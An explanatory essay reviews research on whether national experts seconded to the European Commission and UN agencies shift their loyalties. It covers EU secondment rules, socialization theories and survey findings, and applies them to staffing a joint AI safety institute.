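# Do national experts seconded to international organisations shift their loyalties? The evidence and what it means for joint AI safety institutes

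## What secondment is and why it matters for joint AI safety institutes

Secondment is the temporary loan of an employee from one organisation (the home organisation) to another (the host organisation). Governments lend civil servants and specialists to the European Union, the United Nations and many smaller international bodies, usually for a few years. The host gets expertise that its own staff lack, and the home organisation later gets back someone who knows the international body from the inside.

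Secondment matters for a proposal in AI policy. Several governments could set up a joint AI safety institute, where their experts would test AI systems or do safety research together, and staff much of it with people on loan. The argument that these people could later run a common AI project is roughly that experts who work side by side for some years learn to work as one staff and come to put the common institution ahead of the government that sent them. They would then form a cadre of trained, trusted and available people who could staff and lead a project to build advanced AI, funded and jointly controlled by several states.

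The part about loyalty predates AI policy. The political scientist Ernst Haas put forward a version of it in 1958. Researchers have tested it mainly at the European Commission, the EU's executive body, so the Commission's arrangements need some explaining.

### How the Commission borrows experts

A person on loan to the European Commission is called a seconded national expert, or secondee. The Commission's decision *Laying down rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) still governs these secondments. The Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026), for a post in the department for international partnerships, places the new secondee under the same decision.

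A secondee must have worked for the home organisation for at least twelve months beforehand and must stay in its service throughout the secondment. The home organisation keeps paying the salary, social security and pension. The Commission often adds a living allowance, but it takes some secondees "cost-free" and covers only the expenses of their work. Secondees are therefore cheap labour for the host. *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels*, a study of Dutch secondees in the mid-2000s by Suvarierol and van den Berg, puts the cost to Dutch government organisations at about 3 million euros a year in continued salaries, when 62 Dutch officials were on loan to the Commission.

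The Commission normally takes seconded experts from national, regional and local administrations and from intergovernmental organisations. It can admit staff of non-profit universities, research organisations and other public bodies case by case, but an expert from a private company needs exceptional approval from the commissioner in charge of personnel. This rule is meant to keep private interests out of the Commission's work. An AI safety institute that copied it would shut out most of the people who have built frontier models, unless they first took a public post.

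Home governments also decide which candidates the Commission can consider. Applications must come through official channels, normally the country's permanent representation in Brussels (in effect its embassy to the EU), and the Commission disregards any that candidates or their employers send directly. The recruiting unit then draws up a shortlist and holds interviews, and the Commission chooses from the candidates put forward.

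A first term at the European Commission lasts between six months and two years. The Commission may renew it up to a total of four years and, exceptionally, add up to two more. *Protection of Your Personal Data* (2022), the Commission's notice for applicants, also describes a cooling-off period, which requires someone who has served the full six years to wait another six before a new secondment. Stays tend to be much shorter than six years. Among the Dutch secondees whom Suvarierol and van den Berg surveyed, 17 per cent had terms of less than a year, 34 per cent between one and two years, 30 per cent between two and three, and 19 per cent between three and four. About half therefore had two years or less in which their loyalties could change.

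The list of things a secondee may not do is long:

- hold a middle or senior management post, even as a stand-in for an absent superior;
- attend outside meetings alone, except as an observer or with a specific written mandate;
- negotiate for the Commission or commit it to anything, financially or otherwise;
- sign off the results of his or her own work, which only the Commission can approve.

These limits affect what kind of cadre secondment can produce. A secondee can leave Brussels with four years of experience in preparing policy and none in running a department. If a joint AI safety institute adopted the same terms, its secondees would learn to assess systems together, but other staff would get the experience of leading.

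While on loan, the secondee must act solely in the interests of the EU and may "neither seek nor take instructions" from any government or other outside body. The secondee's duty of loyalty to the EU continues after the secondment ends. Before the secondment begins, the Commission describes the intended duties to the secondee and the home organisation, and both must confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest.

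The home organisation still has some strong ways to influence the secondee. It can end the secondment at three months' notice, or without notice if its "essential interests" require it, and it will decide on the secondee's next job. In *The Compound Machinery of Government*, Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol describe secondees as having a "double allegiance" from the outset. Suvarierol and van den Berg point out that the Commission can use a secondee to find out whether a proposal would be acceptable in a given country, and the country can use the secondee to try to influence the proposal early. The duties in the 2026 vacancy notice include acting as the contact point for relations with certain member states.

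Technical bodies also take staff on secondment. The ECSEL Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for electronics research, based its secondment rules on the Commission's decision and gave nearly identical reasons for them. The European Food Safety Authority uses secondees for scientific risk assessment, among other work, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association. Of these cases, it is probably the closest to an institute that tests AI systems. The legal form carries over to technical bodies easily enough, but it is harder to say whether findings about loyalty do, since most Commission secondees work on policy and not in laboratories.

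### Permanent officials and United Nations staff

Most people who work for the EU institutions are permanent officials, career employees whom the institutions hire and pay themselves, rather than staff on loan. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Civil service* (2024) counted around 51,000 staff, of whom 66 per cent were permanent officials. Article 11 of the EU Staff Regulations, which set out their conditions of employment, requires these officials to serve only the interests of the Union and take no instructions from outside their institution. Secondees are bound by the same duty, in almost the same words.

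On paper, then, a secondee owes the Commission as much independence as a permanent official does. But a permanent official depends less on the government at home, and still has a salary, a pension and a career in Brussels after annoying it.

The equivalent rule for United Nations staff is Article 100 of the UN Charter. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Member states undertake to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff. The duty of independence in the Commission's decision binds the secondee but places no matching obligation on member states.

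In *The international civil service*, Tavadian (2024) argues that international civil servants owe these duties to their organisation and not to its member states, even where the wording suggests otherwise. This protects officials from government pressure, because a government could enforce any legal duties owed directly to it in its own courts. Tavadian is writing about an organisation's own staff. Secondees also have a direct legal tie to a government, through an employment contract or a civil service post, so they lack this protection against pressure from that government.

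Tavadian also searched the founding texts, staff rules and codes of conduct of 35 international organisations for four separate duties: integrity, loyalty, independence and impartiality. Nearly all the organisations recognised all four. This is good evidence of what organisations want from their staff, but it doesn't show whether staff fulfil these duties.

### From Monnet's High Authority to a thousand secondees

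The High Authority, set up in 1952 as the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community and the forerunner of the European Commission, drew most of its staff from the governments of the member states. According to Trondal and colleagues, its first president, Jean Monnet, wanted it to stay small and rely on a flexible group of top experts on secondment, but secondees have never dominated the Commission's staff. The EU adopted its Staff Regulations in 1962 and built a career civil service instead.

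The precedent is awkward for anyone who hopes to build a lasting joint organisation from seconded staff. Monnet's High Authority grew into a powerful common institution while permanent officials took over most of the work.

Secondment later returned as a supplement to permanent staff. The number of secondees at the European Commission rose steadily through the 1990s, especially under Jacques Delors's presidency, and had reached 1,132 by January 2007. It has changed little since. The General Secretariat of the Council's *Geographical data of staff in EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2025) lists 1,050 at the Commission on 31 December 2024, not counting linguists. France (149) and Germany (146) sent the most. Greece sent 90, close to three times the share the Commission uses to judge national balance, while Cyprus sent one.

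The Commission has about one secondee for every thirty of its own people, based on the figure of around 32,000 permanent and contract employees on the European Commission's *Commission staff* page. That understates secondees' weight, because they mostly do policy work. The ratio is closer to one in twelve when they are compared only with the Commission's administrators and managers in the same 2024 data, again without linguists. Secondees are also concentrated in certain departments. According to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*, they are relatively common, at about 10 per cent, in the departments for home affairs, financial services and taxation, all areas where governments guard their own powers.

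### Identity, loyalty, role and conduct

Studies of secondees often fail to distinguish between identity, loyalty, role and conduct. Identity is a person's sense of who they are. Loyalty is about whose interests they put first when interests conflict. Role is what they think their current post requires, and conduct is what they do.

Suppose a national ministry has lent an engineer to a joint AI safety institute. The ministry sends the institute a document in which it argues that a model built in its country is safe to release, and the director asks the engineer to assess the argument. She sees herself first as a citizen of that country (identity), and she would like the ministry to get its way (loyalty). But she believes her post requires her to scrutinise every document equally, whoever wrote it (role), and she reports that the tests do not support the ministry's conclusion (conduct).

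A man from the same ministry sits at the next desk. He cares little about nationality and badly wants the common institute to succeed. Like his colleague, he believes the post calls for candour, but he tones down his criticism because the ministry will decide on his next job. Anyone who asked these two only about their attachments would wrongly predict what each would report.

Which of the four matters depends on what governments want from the institute. If they want honest test reports, role and conduct are enough, and the engineer's feelings about her country don't matter. If they want a group of people for some later project, those people have to bring something with them to the next organisation. Their role can't carry over because it ends with the post, but a loyalty might, or perhaps only skills and acquaintances.

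Real secondees describe similar mixtures. One Dutch official told Suvarierol and van den Berg, "The Commission is my boss, but I will go back." This official still took Dutch interests into account and was careful about criticising the Netherlands, but had also noticed that secondees who sound like national representatives lose authority in the Commission. The official had practical reasons for both the caution and the objectivity, so it would be rash to infer loyalty from either.

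Secondees can also have more than two loyalties. Trondal and colleagues distinguish four: to the home government, the EU as a whole, the secondee's own department, and the secondee's profession and its standards (which they call "epistemic"). This improves on a simple choice between home and host, because the engineer might have written her critical report out of respect for good testing practice, with no particular feeling for the institute. But each type combines a loyalty with a source of instructions, a set of preferences and a code of conduct, so a secondee who takes instructions from the Commission's leadership while caring mostly about the home country does not fit any of them.

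Survey questions can partly separate role, loyalty and conduct. In early 2011 Trondal, Murdoch and Geys sent a questionnaire to all 1,098 secondees then at the Commission and built a dataset of 400. One question was about role: how far respondents felt they acted as a representative of the Commission in their daily work, and how far as a representative of their country's government. Another was about how much they emphasised the best interests of the Commission, and of their home country, when putting forward a proposal. This is closer to loyalty, but it includes some self-reported conduct. For both questions, the researchers compared each person's answer about the Commission with their answer about the country. This at least shows which way someone leans, but a researcher would need to see an actual proposal to learn what the secondee did with it.

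## Theories of how joint work could change loyalty

The idea that working together changes loyalties comes from neofunctionalism, a theory that political scientists developed in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why European states kept handing powers to common institutions. Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community and credited it with the "power to redirect the loyalties and expectations of political actors". Other researchers have since explained how officials in joint bodies behave without assuming that their loyalties change. Some of these explanations predict the same behaviour as neofunctionalism during a secondment but different behaviour afterwards, so it matters which is right if a joint AI safety institute is supposed to create a cadre of experts whose commitment to joint work outlasts their secondments.

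### Haas's shift of loyalty

Haas defined political integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities to a new centre, whose institutions have or demand authority over the existing states. Trondal, in *The 'Parallel Administration' of the European Commission*, takes this to mean that the new loyalties would replace national ones. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, points out that in Haas's definition the end result is a new political community "superimposed over" the old ones, which is a weaker claim. Rosamond's reading fits the wording better, and it means a French official could meet the definition and remain loyal to France.

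*Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter 2009) explains why loyalties should shift more with experience. The theory assumes that people are self-interested and able to learn. They turn to a common institution because their own country cannot solve some problem alone. There they see what common policies can achieve, and they get used to bargaining in which nobody vetoes outright and everyone gives up something to gain something else. They then revise their view of where their interests lie and handle more matters through the common institution, which gives them more of the same experience, so longer membership means more learning. The intensity of contact also matters, because in Haas's view frequent interaction leaves participants "locked in".

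Haas was thinking mainly of political parties, trade unions and business associations. Leon Lindberg, the other leading early neofunctionalist, paid more attention to government officials. He noticed that the Community's working groups brought thousands of officials into regular contact with one another and with Commission staff, and he expected this contact to socialize them. Later writers called the process *engrenage*, after the French word for the meshing of gears. Secondment is a concentrated form of it, since a secondee works among foreign colleagues every day. But Lindberg did not claim that officials' loyalties would shift, and his own definition of integration mentions only expectations and activities.

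Haas later withdrew the claim too. In a footnote in *The Study of Regional Integration* (1970), he dropped the definition based on loyalties and accepted a criticism by the political scientist Joseph Nye. By the mid-1970s Haas had declared the whole theory obsolete, but other scholars revived it after European integration picked up again in the 1980s. Critics had long complained that neofunctionalists underrated nationalism, and the French boycott that paralysed the Community in 1965 and 1966 supported their point. In his revised version of the theory, Niemann tries to specify the conditions under which socialization happens instead of treating it as a constant force.

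What Haas meant by loyalty is also somewhat unclear. According to Rosamond, it depended on how people thought their interests would best be served, which is a weaker sense than the everyday one. An official loyal in this sense would back a joint AI project for as long as it seemed to serve their interests, but would have no particular reason to stick with it through a bad year. Much later, Haas added that values shape interests and that many of those values are not material, which leaves room for a deeper change in loyalty.

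### Calculation, role playing and persuasion

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, identified three mechanisms for this process: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion (being persuaded that a norm is right). The engineer on loan to a joint AI safety institute can illustrate all three. The institute requires its staff to report every failed safety test to all member governments simultaneously. Her ministry would prefer to hear about failures in its own country's models before other governments do. She follows the institute's rule from her first month.

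A seconded expert may avoid tipping off her ministry out of self-interest. The director will decide whether to extend her stay, and her colleagues would stop trusting her if they found out. If the ministry offered her a promotion in return for early warnings, she would reconsider. This calculation does not by itself count as socialization, because only her incentives have changed since she arrived.

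She may instead be playing a role. She learned the rule by watching others, and she follows it because that is what testers at the institute do. She no longer weighs the consequences each time, though she may privately think the ministry has a point. Checkel calls this Type I socialization, in which people know what the group expects and act on it whether or not they agree. When she returns to the ministry, she will have a different role that doesn't include the institute's rule.

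Under normative suasion, she changes her mind. She puts the ministry's objections to her colleagues, they argue for months, and she becomes convinced that a government should not be able to keep a failure secret when it might also affect models elsewhere. This is Type II socialization, or internalization. Back home, she presses the ministry to share its own test failures, even though doing so does not help her career.

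The engineer's reports from the institute look the same in all three cases. Hooghe (2005) points out in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* that researchers can't infer preferences from behaviour, so they have to ask people directly and accept that some will lie or will not know. To tell calculation from internalization, Hooghe suggests checking whether people's preferences change when their material incentives do. The engineer's return home comes close to such a test, because the host can no longer extend her stay or make her working life unpleasant.

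The mechanisms can also operate together or in sequence. *Instrumental calculation, cognitive role-playing, or both?* (2012) proposes a two-dimensional framework in which the same secondee can both calculate and play a role. When someone joins an organisation, incentives, persuasion and imitation may all push the same way, and Hooghe thinks it impossible to separate them at that stage. Conviction may come later, but a secondment of one or two years may not leave much time for it to develop.

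### Following the cues of the present job

Organisation theorists, notably Morten Egeberg and Jarle Trondal, start from the premise that people can deal with only a few things at a time. The organisation they work in largely determines which things those are, through the files, meetings and colleagues it assigns them. An official who moves to a new post therefore begins to see problems from the perspective of that post. This shift does not require a change of conviction, and the official may not even notice it. The next post will bring different influences, and Trondal describes the effects of this process as modest in both depth and permanence.

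Most people belong to several organisations, so the theory needs a rule for which one prevails. Trondal (2006), in *An Institutional Perspective on Representation*, calls this rule the "logic of primacy", under which a person's primary affiliation shapes how they see their role and secondary affiliations change that view only slightly.

It isn't obvious whether a secondee's primary affiliation is the home ministry or the Commission, and Trondal has argued for each. The paper on the "parallel administration" treats the home ministry as primary because it pays the secondee, the stay is short and most secondees go back. It therefore predicts that secondees will remain more national than supranational in outlook. The 2006 article treats the Commission as primary because secondees swear loyalty to it, and predicts that they will be more supranational than national while they are there.

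The theory has a serious weakness if researchers can choose the primary affiliation after seeing the results, because it will then fit any result. They would have to say in advance what makes an affiliation primary. A secondee's primary affiliation would be the host if judged by working hours, but the home employer if judged by pay or the next job.

The prediction is firmer for the period after secondees return, when the experience should leave few lasting traces. If their primary affiliation was the host, their outlook should shift back once they work mainly for their home organisation again, and if it was always the home organisation, their outlook should have changed little in the first place. This is less discouraging for pooled AI development than it sounds, because the same theory implies that a common project could win its staff's commitment by becoming their main employer, wherever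 they had worked before.

Officials may also rise above national interests without becoming attached to the host. Egeberg (1998), in *Transcending Intergovernmentalism?*, contrasts the neofunctionalist shift of loyalty with the possibility that officials keep the specialist roles they acquired in ministries and agencies at home. An environment official who joins the Commission's environment department can keep thinking as an environment official. Trondal notes that the Commission divides its work mainly by policy sector, as national governments do, so secondees often work with people who share their specialism.

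Trondal (2006) argues that secondees are more likely to develop a supranational role when their new work differs from their old work, while similar work strengthens their professional and departmental roles. The work at a joint AI safety institute would probably be similar, since an evaluator from a national testing body would run much the same kinds of test under similar standards. That should make cooperation easy, but it would give the evaluator little reason to acquire a new loyalty.

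Some researchers in this tradition expect deeper effects. In *Are international bureaucracies vehicles for the common good?*, Veggeland and Trondal (2012) dispute the common view that international bureaucracies cannot profoundly shape the roles and identities of their staff. In some of the theories that Trondal reviews, organisations with strong values change people permanently, so that officials "go native" and then "stay native". But national ministries have strong values too, and they have usually had many more years to instil them in secondees.

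### Support that predates the posting

Staff who favour common institutions may never have changed at all. Hooghe lists several other reasons why they might hold such views:

- **Self-selection.** People who already like international cooperation are more likely to apply.
- **Selective recruitment.** The organisation picks candidates who share its aims.
- **Self-interest.** Supporting the organisation pays, for the individual or for the individual's country.
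- **Upbringing and earlier career at home.** People from federal countries, for example, are used to several levels of government and may find one more level easier to accept.

Self-selection among secondees is plausible, since most of those Trondal surveyed for the 2006 article said they had favoured EU integration before they arrived. The effect of recruitment is less clear, because home governments nominate the candidates. A government that wanted a reliable informant in Brussels might choose someone unenthusiastic about common institutions. Selection could therefore lower initial support as well as raise it.

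Socialization builds up through experience, whereas a person acting out of self-interest responds to current incentives, however long they have been in the post. Hooghe expects self-interest to prevail where the stakes are material, large and easy to estimate, above all where careers are involved. Socialization more easily shapes broad values, such as a belief in international cooperation. That would explain why the engineer's colleague wanted the common institute to succeed but still toned down his criticism.

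People can learn either national loyalty or supranationalism in their home country. Children know their nationality by six or seven and pick up basic political beliefs as teenagers, long before they work for an international organisation. Hooghe expects people who have worked only in their own civil service to value service to the nation most, and people who have worked abroad to be more open to international norms. In surveys of senior Commission officials, Hooghe found that national background explained their views better than years in the Commission did.

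### Starting point and slope

Hooghe puts these explanations on one graph, with time in the organisation along the bottom and support for its norms up the side. Self-selection and selective recruitment happen before the first day of work, so they change how high the line starts. The same reasoning applies to upbringing. Socialization makes the line rise over time. Self-interest produces a flat line that moves up or down only when the incentives change.

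Theory also suggests that staff should change fastest when they are new, because they are disoriented and keen to fit in, and more slowly as their views settle. Young recruits with little relevant experience should change more than older ones. Cohesive organisations should have more effect than fragmented ones, where staff may absorb the norms of their own unit instead. Most secondees arrive with careers behind them and leave within a few years. Even if socialization works as its proponents believe, Hooghe's reasoning therefore implies that they should change more slowly and for less time.

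A single survey may not show whether people arrived with their views or developed them on the job. Suppose one institute hires people who score 5 on a seven-point scale of support for common institutions, and their views never change. Another hires people who score 4 and gain a quarter of a point each year. After four years both groups score 5, although only the second group's views have changed.

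Comparing staff with different lengths of service helps, but if sceptics leave sooner, support can appear to rise with service even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose five of ten recruits score 6 for support and five score 4, for an average of 5. If four of the sceptics leave within two years, the six who remain average about 5.7. They now look more supportive than newcomers, which could be mistaken for evidence that working at the institute changed their views.

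Ideally, Hooghe would separate selection from socialization by comparing applicants with suitable people who chose not to apply, and successful applicants with rejected ones, but such data are hard to get. Secondees offer a partial substitute because many of them go home, where they can be compared with colleagues who never left.

### What each account predicts

In the table, "before" compares future secondees with similar colleagues who stay at home.

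| Account | Before secondment | During secondment | After return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty transfer (Haas) | Much like colleagues | Support for the common institution grows with time and contact | Support lasts while the institution seems to serve the person's interests |
| Normative suasion (Type II) | Much like colleagues | Support grows as arguments convince | Support lasts, even without reward |
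| Role playing (Type I) | Much like colleagues | Conduct follows the host's norms once learned; convictions may not | Conduct follows the home organisation's norms again |
| Strategic calculation and self-interest | Depends on incentives at home | Follows current incentives, including the next job; time alone has no effect | Follows incentives at home |
| Primary affiliation, if the host is primary | Much like colleagues | Outlook moves towards the host soon after arrival | Outlook moves back |
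| Primary affiliation, if home remains primary | Much like colleagues | Little change | Little change |
| Self-selection and selective recruitment | Already different, usually more supportive | Same level as before | Same level as before |
| Upbringing and earlier career | Differs by country and background | Same differences | Same differences |

A single survey of serving staff covers only the middle column. If it finds strong support for the host, that could mean that the staff have changed their convictions, that they are playing a role, that supporting the host currently benefits them, or that they already supported it when they applied. A finding that support rises with length of service would be evidence against selection alone, but only if the researchers could rule out that less supportive staff had left sooner.

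Experts who have returned home are more informative than those still on secondment, because any loyalty they internalized should persist after their surroundings change. If they think and act like colleagues who never left, it is hard to argue that secondment changed them permanently. Continued support for the international organisation is harder to interpret, because they may have supported it before they left. Researchers would therefore also need to know their earlier views.

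Returnees are also a selected group. Trondal cites the anthropologist Cris Shore's observation that most secondees want to stay on when their term ends. Those who manage to stay may be the ones who changed most, so a study of people who returned to their ministries may understate the effect of secondment.

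## Surveys comparing permanent staff with short and long service

If working for an international organisation changes people's loyalties, staff who have been there for twenty years should differ from staff who arrived last year. Permanent officials are a good group to check, because they stay far longer than secondees and depend on the organisation for their careers. If long service barely changes their loyalties, a two-year secondment is unlikely to have much effect.

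### Senior officials at the European Commission

Hooghe surveyed the Commission's most senior staff: the directors-general who run its departments, their deputies, directors, senior advisers and the heads of commissioners' private offices. Socialization ought to succeed at the Commission, because it has an explicit mission to put the European interest first and it recruits and promotes its own staff with little interference from governments.

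In the first round, between 1995 and 1997, Hooghe interviewed officials for eighty minutes on average and then gave them a questionnaire, which 105 out of 204 completed (51 per cent). In the second round, in 2001 and 2002, Hooghe sent a questionnaire by post to 230 officials. Replies were slow, so Hooghe travelled to Brussels and had fifteen people fill it in there, which brought the total to 93 (40 per cent). Together the rounds produced 198 completed questionnaires, though some officials may have answered twice.

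The survey measured support for supranationalism by averaging officials' responses to two statements, each on a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour). One statement was that the Commission should be the government of the European Union. The other, scored in reverse, was that member states should be the Union's central pillars. Officials averaged 4.6, slightly above the neutral 4. Their length of service averaged almost 19 years and ranged from one year to 41.

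Hooghe's regression estimated that, among officials alike on the other things measured, each additional year of service went with 0.014 points more support. At that rate, an official would need about 71 years to move from a neutral 4 to a mildly supportive 5. The standard error is also 0.014, which gives a 95 per cent range of −0.013 to 0.041, so the true figure could easily be zero. Even at the top of that range, a one-point change would take 24 years.

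The figure of 71 years also combines two surveys with different results. When Hooghe analysed them separately, each additional year of service was associated with 0.027 points more support in 1996 and 0.007 points less in 2002, though neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The whole Commission had resigned in 1999 over allegations of fraud and mismanagement, and Hooghe thinks the crisis unsettled officials' views.

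Without these adjustments, longer-serving officials were more supportive, with a weak but statistically significant correlation of 0.16 between length of service and support. However, they also came more often from federal countries and had spent fewer years in a national civil service, and both were associated with higher support. Anyone simply comparing veterans with newcomers would have mistaken the effect of these differences for socialization. But holding national service constant may also remove part of the effect of working in Brussels, since a year at the Commission is a year not spent in a national ministry.

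### What predicted support better

The table gives Hooghe's estimates of how much support changed with each characteristic, in points on the seven-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Difference between officials | All 198 answers | The 78 who joined before age 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One more year at the Commission | +0.014 (0.014) | +0.077 (0.032) |
| One point higher on a 0–12 index of regional power in the home country | +0.187 (0.042) | +0.077 (0.083) |
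| One point further right on an 11-point political scale | −0.110 (0.075) | −0.345 (0.139) |
| One more year in a national civil service | −0.031 (0.019) | +0.070 (0.103) |
| One million more people in the home country | −0.012 (0.005) | −0.013 (0.009) |

Coming from a federal country was the strongest predictor of support. Other things equal, an official near the bottom of the index of regional power would score 3.8 for support, and one near the top would score 5.7. At 0.014 points a year, an official would need more than 130 years of service to make up that difference. Officials from Belgium or Germany were more supportive than otherwise similar ones from Britain or France, which matches Hooghe's expectation about upbringing.

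The 198 answers are somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the officials came from only fifteen member states and everyone from the same country has the same score on the index. Something else about Belgium or Germany could therefore explain the federal effect. Connolly and Kassim (2016), in *'Supranationalism' in Question*, checked this in a later survey and found that the effect remained when they left out both countries.

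In the full sample, party ideology and earlier national service meet only a lenient threshold for statistical significance, one that chance alone would meet up to 15 per cent of the time, although Hooghe calls them "highly significant". Taken at face value, ten years in a national civil service was associated with about 0.3 points less support. Hooghe (2012), in *The European Commission in the 21st Century*, again found that former national civil servants were less supranationalist, this time among 1,901 officials surveyed in 2008. Length of service did not distinguish supporters from sceptics. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a joint institute that borrowed staff from ministries would start with a less supportive group.

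Self-selection seems to explain only part of officials' support. When Hooghe asked why they had joined, about a quarter mentioned European integration as an ideal, while 39 per cent wanted to build a career and 21 per cent mentioned national connections, such as a government asking them to apply. They were often recalling decisions made decades earlier, and someone who joined for the salary may still have been pro-European. Top officials' views were also not very far from those of other elites. Across thirteen policy areas, support for decisions at EU level averaged 65 per cent among top officials, 56 per cent among national elites and 53 per cent among the public.

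### Officials who joined before thirty

By contrast, among the 78 officials who joined before they turned 30, each additional year of service was associated with 0.077 points more support. At that rate, a one-point change would take about 13 years. The uncertainty is wide, as two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range of 0.014 to 0.140 points a year, or about 7 to 70 years per point.

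Hooghe attributes the difference to youth and inexperience, as the theory predicts. If so, almost all socialization at the Commission happens to people who arrive young. The explanation is plausible, but Hooghe could not test it in a single equation because the measure combining service with age at entry was almost identical to service alone (a correlation of 0.97). Hooghe instead compared two separate regressions, one of them on a fairly small group.

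Dependence on the Commission would also explain the figures. People who join in their twenties and stay have spent most of their working lives there. Their promotions, pensions and friendships all depend on it, and they have little to go back to. Their support may have grown because of this dependence rather than because they were young when they joined.

Hooghe found no sign that people change fastest when they first arrive. Newcomers' support rose no faster than that of their seasoned colleagues, whether the cutoff for newcomers was two, three, five or seven years of service. In interviews, recent arrivals described watching and trying to understand how the place worked. An Italian official had arrived with opinions and voiced them, but said that most of the effort at the beginning went into understanding. This weakens the hope that a short secondment captures the most formative part of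 a long career.

### Recruitment years and departures

A one-time survey can't separate the effect of length of service from the effect of when someone joined, because officials who have served longer also joined earlier. An official with 35 years of service in 2002 had joined in 1967, when the Community had six members and many of its staff remembered the war. An official with five years had joined in 1997. An older Dutch official told Hooghe, "I am a child of the war," and said that people of that generation would do anything to avoid another one. Someone like that may have joined with a score of 6 and never changed.

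This problem probably affects the early joiners most. People rarely become directors within a few years of starting work, so most of the 78 must already have had long careers. The estimate of 0.077 would then rest largely on comparing people who joined in the 1960s and early 1970s with people who joined in the 1980s. Pooling two surveys about six years apart does little to separate the effect of time from that of generation.

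Departures are another difficulty, since more than half of the people Hooghe interviewed for the first survey had left the Commission by September 2001. The sample also includes only officials who had reached the top. If the Commission preferred to promote supportive officials, its senior veterans would look more supportive than the people they started out with. If enthusiasts left in disgust after the 1999 crisis, the figures could miss a real growth in support. About half of the officials did not answer in the first round and 60 per cent did not in the second, and they may have held different views.

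Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues raise similar objections to one-time surveys in general in *Do international institutions matter?* The figure of 71 years comes from converting a difference between groups of people into a rate of change, and nobody observed an official changing at that rate. The figure is still evidence against strong socialization. A slope so close to zero could hide a large effect only if differences between generations or the departure of some officials biased the result in the opposite direction by nearly the same amount.

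### Views about the EU and loyalty to it

Hooghe measured support with two statements about how Europe should be governed. An official could think it absurd for the Commission to become a government and still refuse every favour to their home ministry. Connolly and Kassim object that Hooghe never explains why a preference for one form of government should show whether the Commission has influenced someone. They also point out that the scale does not distinguish federalists from people who like the existing division of powers, and that senior managers hold unusual views even by Commission standards.

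In 2002, 86 per cent of the officials Hooghe surveyed felt fairly or very attached to their own country, and 75 per cent felt that way about Europe. Yet none described themselves as having only a national identity, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Most had added Europe to an attachment they already had.

A second scale in the same article comes closer to measuring loyalty. In 1996, Hooghe asked officials whether too many officials let their nationality interfere with their professional judgment, and whether it hurt the Commission when one nationality dominated a department. Agreement counted as support for independence from national influence. Length of service made no detectable difference to this support, but career incentives did. Officials whose compatriots had well-organised networks in Brussels, which can help with promotion, were much less supportive, by about 0.8 points for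 each step on a three-point measure of how organised the networks were. The pattern was absent in 2002, but by then Hooghe had changed the questions and the Commission had overhauled its promotion rules.

A joint AI safety institute would need this kind of independence more than enthusiasm for world government, because its evaluators have to report honestly on models from their own countries. The 1996 result suggests that evaluators' career prospects would influence their honesty more than their years of service would, although it comes from one survey of 105 people.

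Connolly and Kassim found that the choice of question can reverse the result. Among the 5,545 Commission staff who answered their 2014 survey, those with longer service were less supportive of a supranational European state but more likely to agree that their role was above all to work for the interests of the EU. Of those who had joined before 1985, 93 per cent agreed with the second statement, against 85 per cent of those who had joined since 2010. That statement closely follows the duty set out in the Staff Regulations, so longer-serving staff may have internalized the duty or may just know the expected answer better.

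All of these surveys rely on what officials say about themselves, though Hooghe thinks senior people who answered voluntarily and anonymously were less likely to conceal their views. One official disliked the format, covered the questionnaire with critical comments and refused to take a position on any item.

### Permanent and temporary careers

Length of service may matter less than the terms on which people serve. *Working for Europe?* (Suvarierol, Busuioc and Groenleer, 2013) compares staff with different career arrangements in the Commission and in the EU's specialised agencies. The agencies resemble a technical institute more closely than a policy department does. The study uses interviews and surveys from 2005 to 2011 covering 279 people: 82 Commission officials, 90 Dutch secondees, 67 agency staff, and 40 agency directors and management board members.

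Suvarierol and colleagues argue that career arrangements shape how people deal with the organisation, so different arrangements socialize people in different ways and with different results. A permanent official and a temporary specialist can work near each other for three years and still form different ideas of what working for Europe means. Connolly and Kassim read the study as support for the view that much is settled before the work starts, because it counts recruitment as part of socialization.

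The comparison was qualitative and pooled material from four sources, so it can't provide a rate of change to compare with Hooghe's. It is still relevant to an institute where permanent employees run the laboratories and secondees rotate through them. Working in the same place would be a poor reason to expect the same commitment from both groups.

### Two United Nations humanitarian agencies

Mele, Anderfuhren-Biget and Varone looked outside Europe in *Conflicts of Interest in International Organizations*. In 2011 and early 2012 they surveyed about 1,400 staff of two UN humanitarian organisations, which chose to remain anonymous. They asked how often respondents faced conflicts between the interests of their native country and those of the organisation, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), which is more concrete than asking for opinions on governance.

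The response rate was 34 per cent in the first organisation, which is based mainly in Geneva, and under 14 per cent in the second, where many people do emergency work in remote places. Because the personnel departments sent out the questionnaire, respondents may have been less frank about a conflict that UN rules treat as a serious risk. More than 40 per cent of respondents did not state their sex or age, perhaps because they worried about being identified or got bored before the end.

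Professional staff and directors reported fewer conflicts than General Service staff, who do administrative and support work (an average of 1.70 against 2.33). Mele and colleagues had expected senior staff to report more, since governments lobby hardest over senior posts. Field staff reported more conflicts than headquarters staff (2.12 against 1.67). Longer service went with slightly fewer conflicts. Once the researchers accounted for grade, roughly seven more years went with a score about a tenth of a point lower.

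The difference between grades that Mele and colleagues found was between professionals, whom the UN recruits internationally and moves around, and General Service staff, whom it mostly hires locally. Junior and senior professionals did not differ significantly, so the result is not evidence that people become more loyal as they rise.

To explain the result, the researchers interviewed 17 respondents between September 2013 and February 2014, chosen mainly from the two surprising groups, junior staff with many conflicts and senior staff with few. Local employees lived among people who wanted favours from them, such as jobs for acquaintances. Some had wanted to join political protests in their own country but could not because UN staff must stay neutral. Governments also cultivated clerical staff for small pieces of information. One interviewee noticed that a country's diplomats knew more about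 a document's progress than the interviewee did. A joint AI safety institute would have people in similar positions, such as the administrator who knows when a critical test report is due out and whether it can still be changed.
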